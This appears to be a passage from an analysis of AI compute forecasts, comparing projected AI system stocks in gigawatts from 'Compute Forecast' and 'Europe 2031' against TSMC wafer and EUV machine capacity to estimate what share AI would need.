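Some forecasters set AI's share of chipmaking capacity directly, while others derive it from their growth rates. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, put a ceiling of about 40 percent on AI's share of TSMC's combined 5 and 3 nm capacity by 2027, up from at most 3 percent in 2023. That ceiling assumes that AI chip production doubles every year and TSMC builds no new capacity. Dean forecast slower growth, with the total area of AI chips produced rising 8.3-fold between 2023 and 2027. That implies a share of up to 25 percent, or about 14 percent if TSMC also expanded by 15 percent a year, as Dean expected.

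Dean concluded that wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, and that afterwards they would slow its growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. But wafers became a limit in 2026. Adding the two nodes together hid the shortage, because the big designers had all moved to 3 nm. AI's share there was much higher than its share of the two nodes combined, which was probably still well below 40 percent.

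The group has since lowered its long-range forecast, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), a supplement to a scenario about Europe and AI. In the 2025 version, the world's AI capacity reached 435 gigawatts by 2030. An earlier draft of Europe 2031 puts the revised figure at 300 gigawatts but doesn't give a corresponding share of wafers.

These figures are stocks, meaning all the AI systems running at a given time, while the EUV calculation gives yearly output. To compare them, one has to add up the output:

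stock at the end = stock at the start + everything made in between − systems retired

Europe 2031 estimates that the stock of AI systems was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If no systems retire, reaching 435 gigawatts by the end of 2030 requires 405 gigawatts of new systems. The table's rows for 2026 to 2030, which assume that all EUV machines serve AI, total 580 to 650 gigawatts, so AI would have to use an average of 62 to 70 percent of the machines' capacity over those years. The revised forecast would require 42 to 47 percent.

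Europe 2031 estimates that EUV machines could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI systems from 2026 to 2031, close to the sum of the table's six rows. It assigns half of that capacity to AI, which gives 390 to 430 gigawatts. This is a six-year total, so it isn't comparable to Patel's 200 gigawatts for a single year.

The 50 percent is also an upper bound rather than a prediction. Europe 2031 forecasts a stock of 373 gigawatts in 2031, 343 more than at the start of 2026. Making those 343 gigawatts would take 39 to 44 percent of EUV capacity, or up to 48 percent if all the systems from before 2026 were retired by then and had to be replaced. If AI's share stayed at about a third, near the middle of the estimates for 2026, the machines would produce 260 to 290 gigawatts. Reallocation would then have to supply only about 50 to 80 of the 343 gigawatts, and growth in the number of machines would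 supply the rest.

Even this may overstate the need for reallocation. Patel's gigawatts cover only the power the servers draw. Figures for data centres often include cooling and electrical losses, which he says add 20 to 30 percent. If Europe 2031's stocks include this overhead, the new servers themselves would draw about 275 gigawatts, and making them would take 32 to 35 percent of EUV capacity. AI could then reach the forecast with about the share of EUV capacity it already had in 2026.
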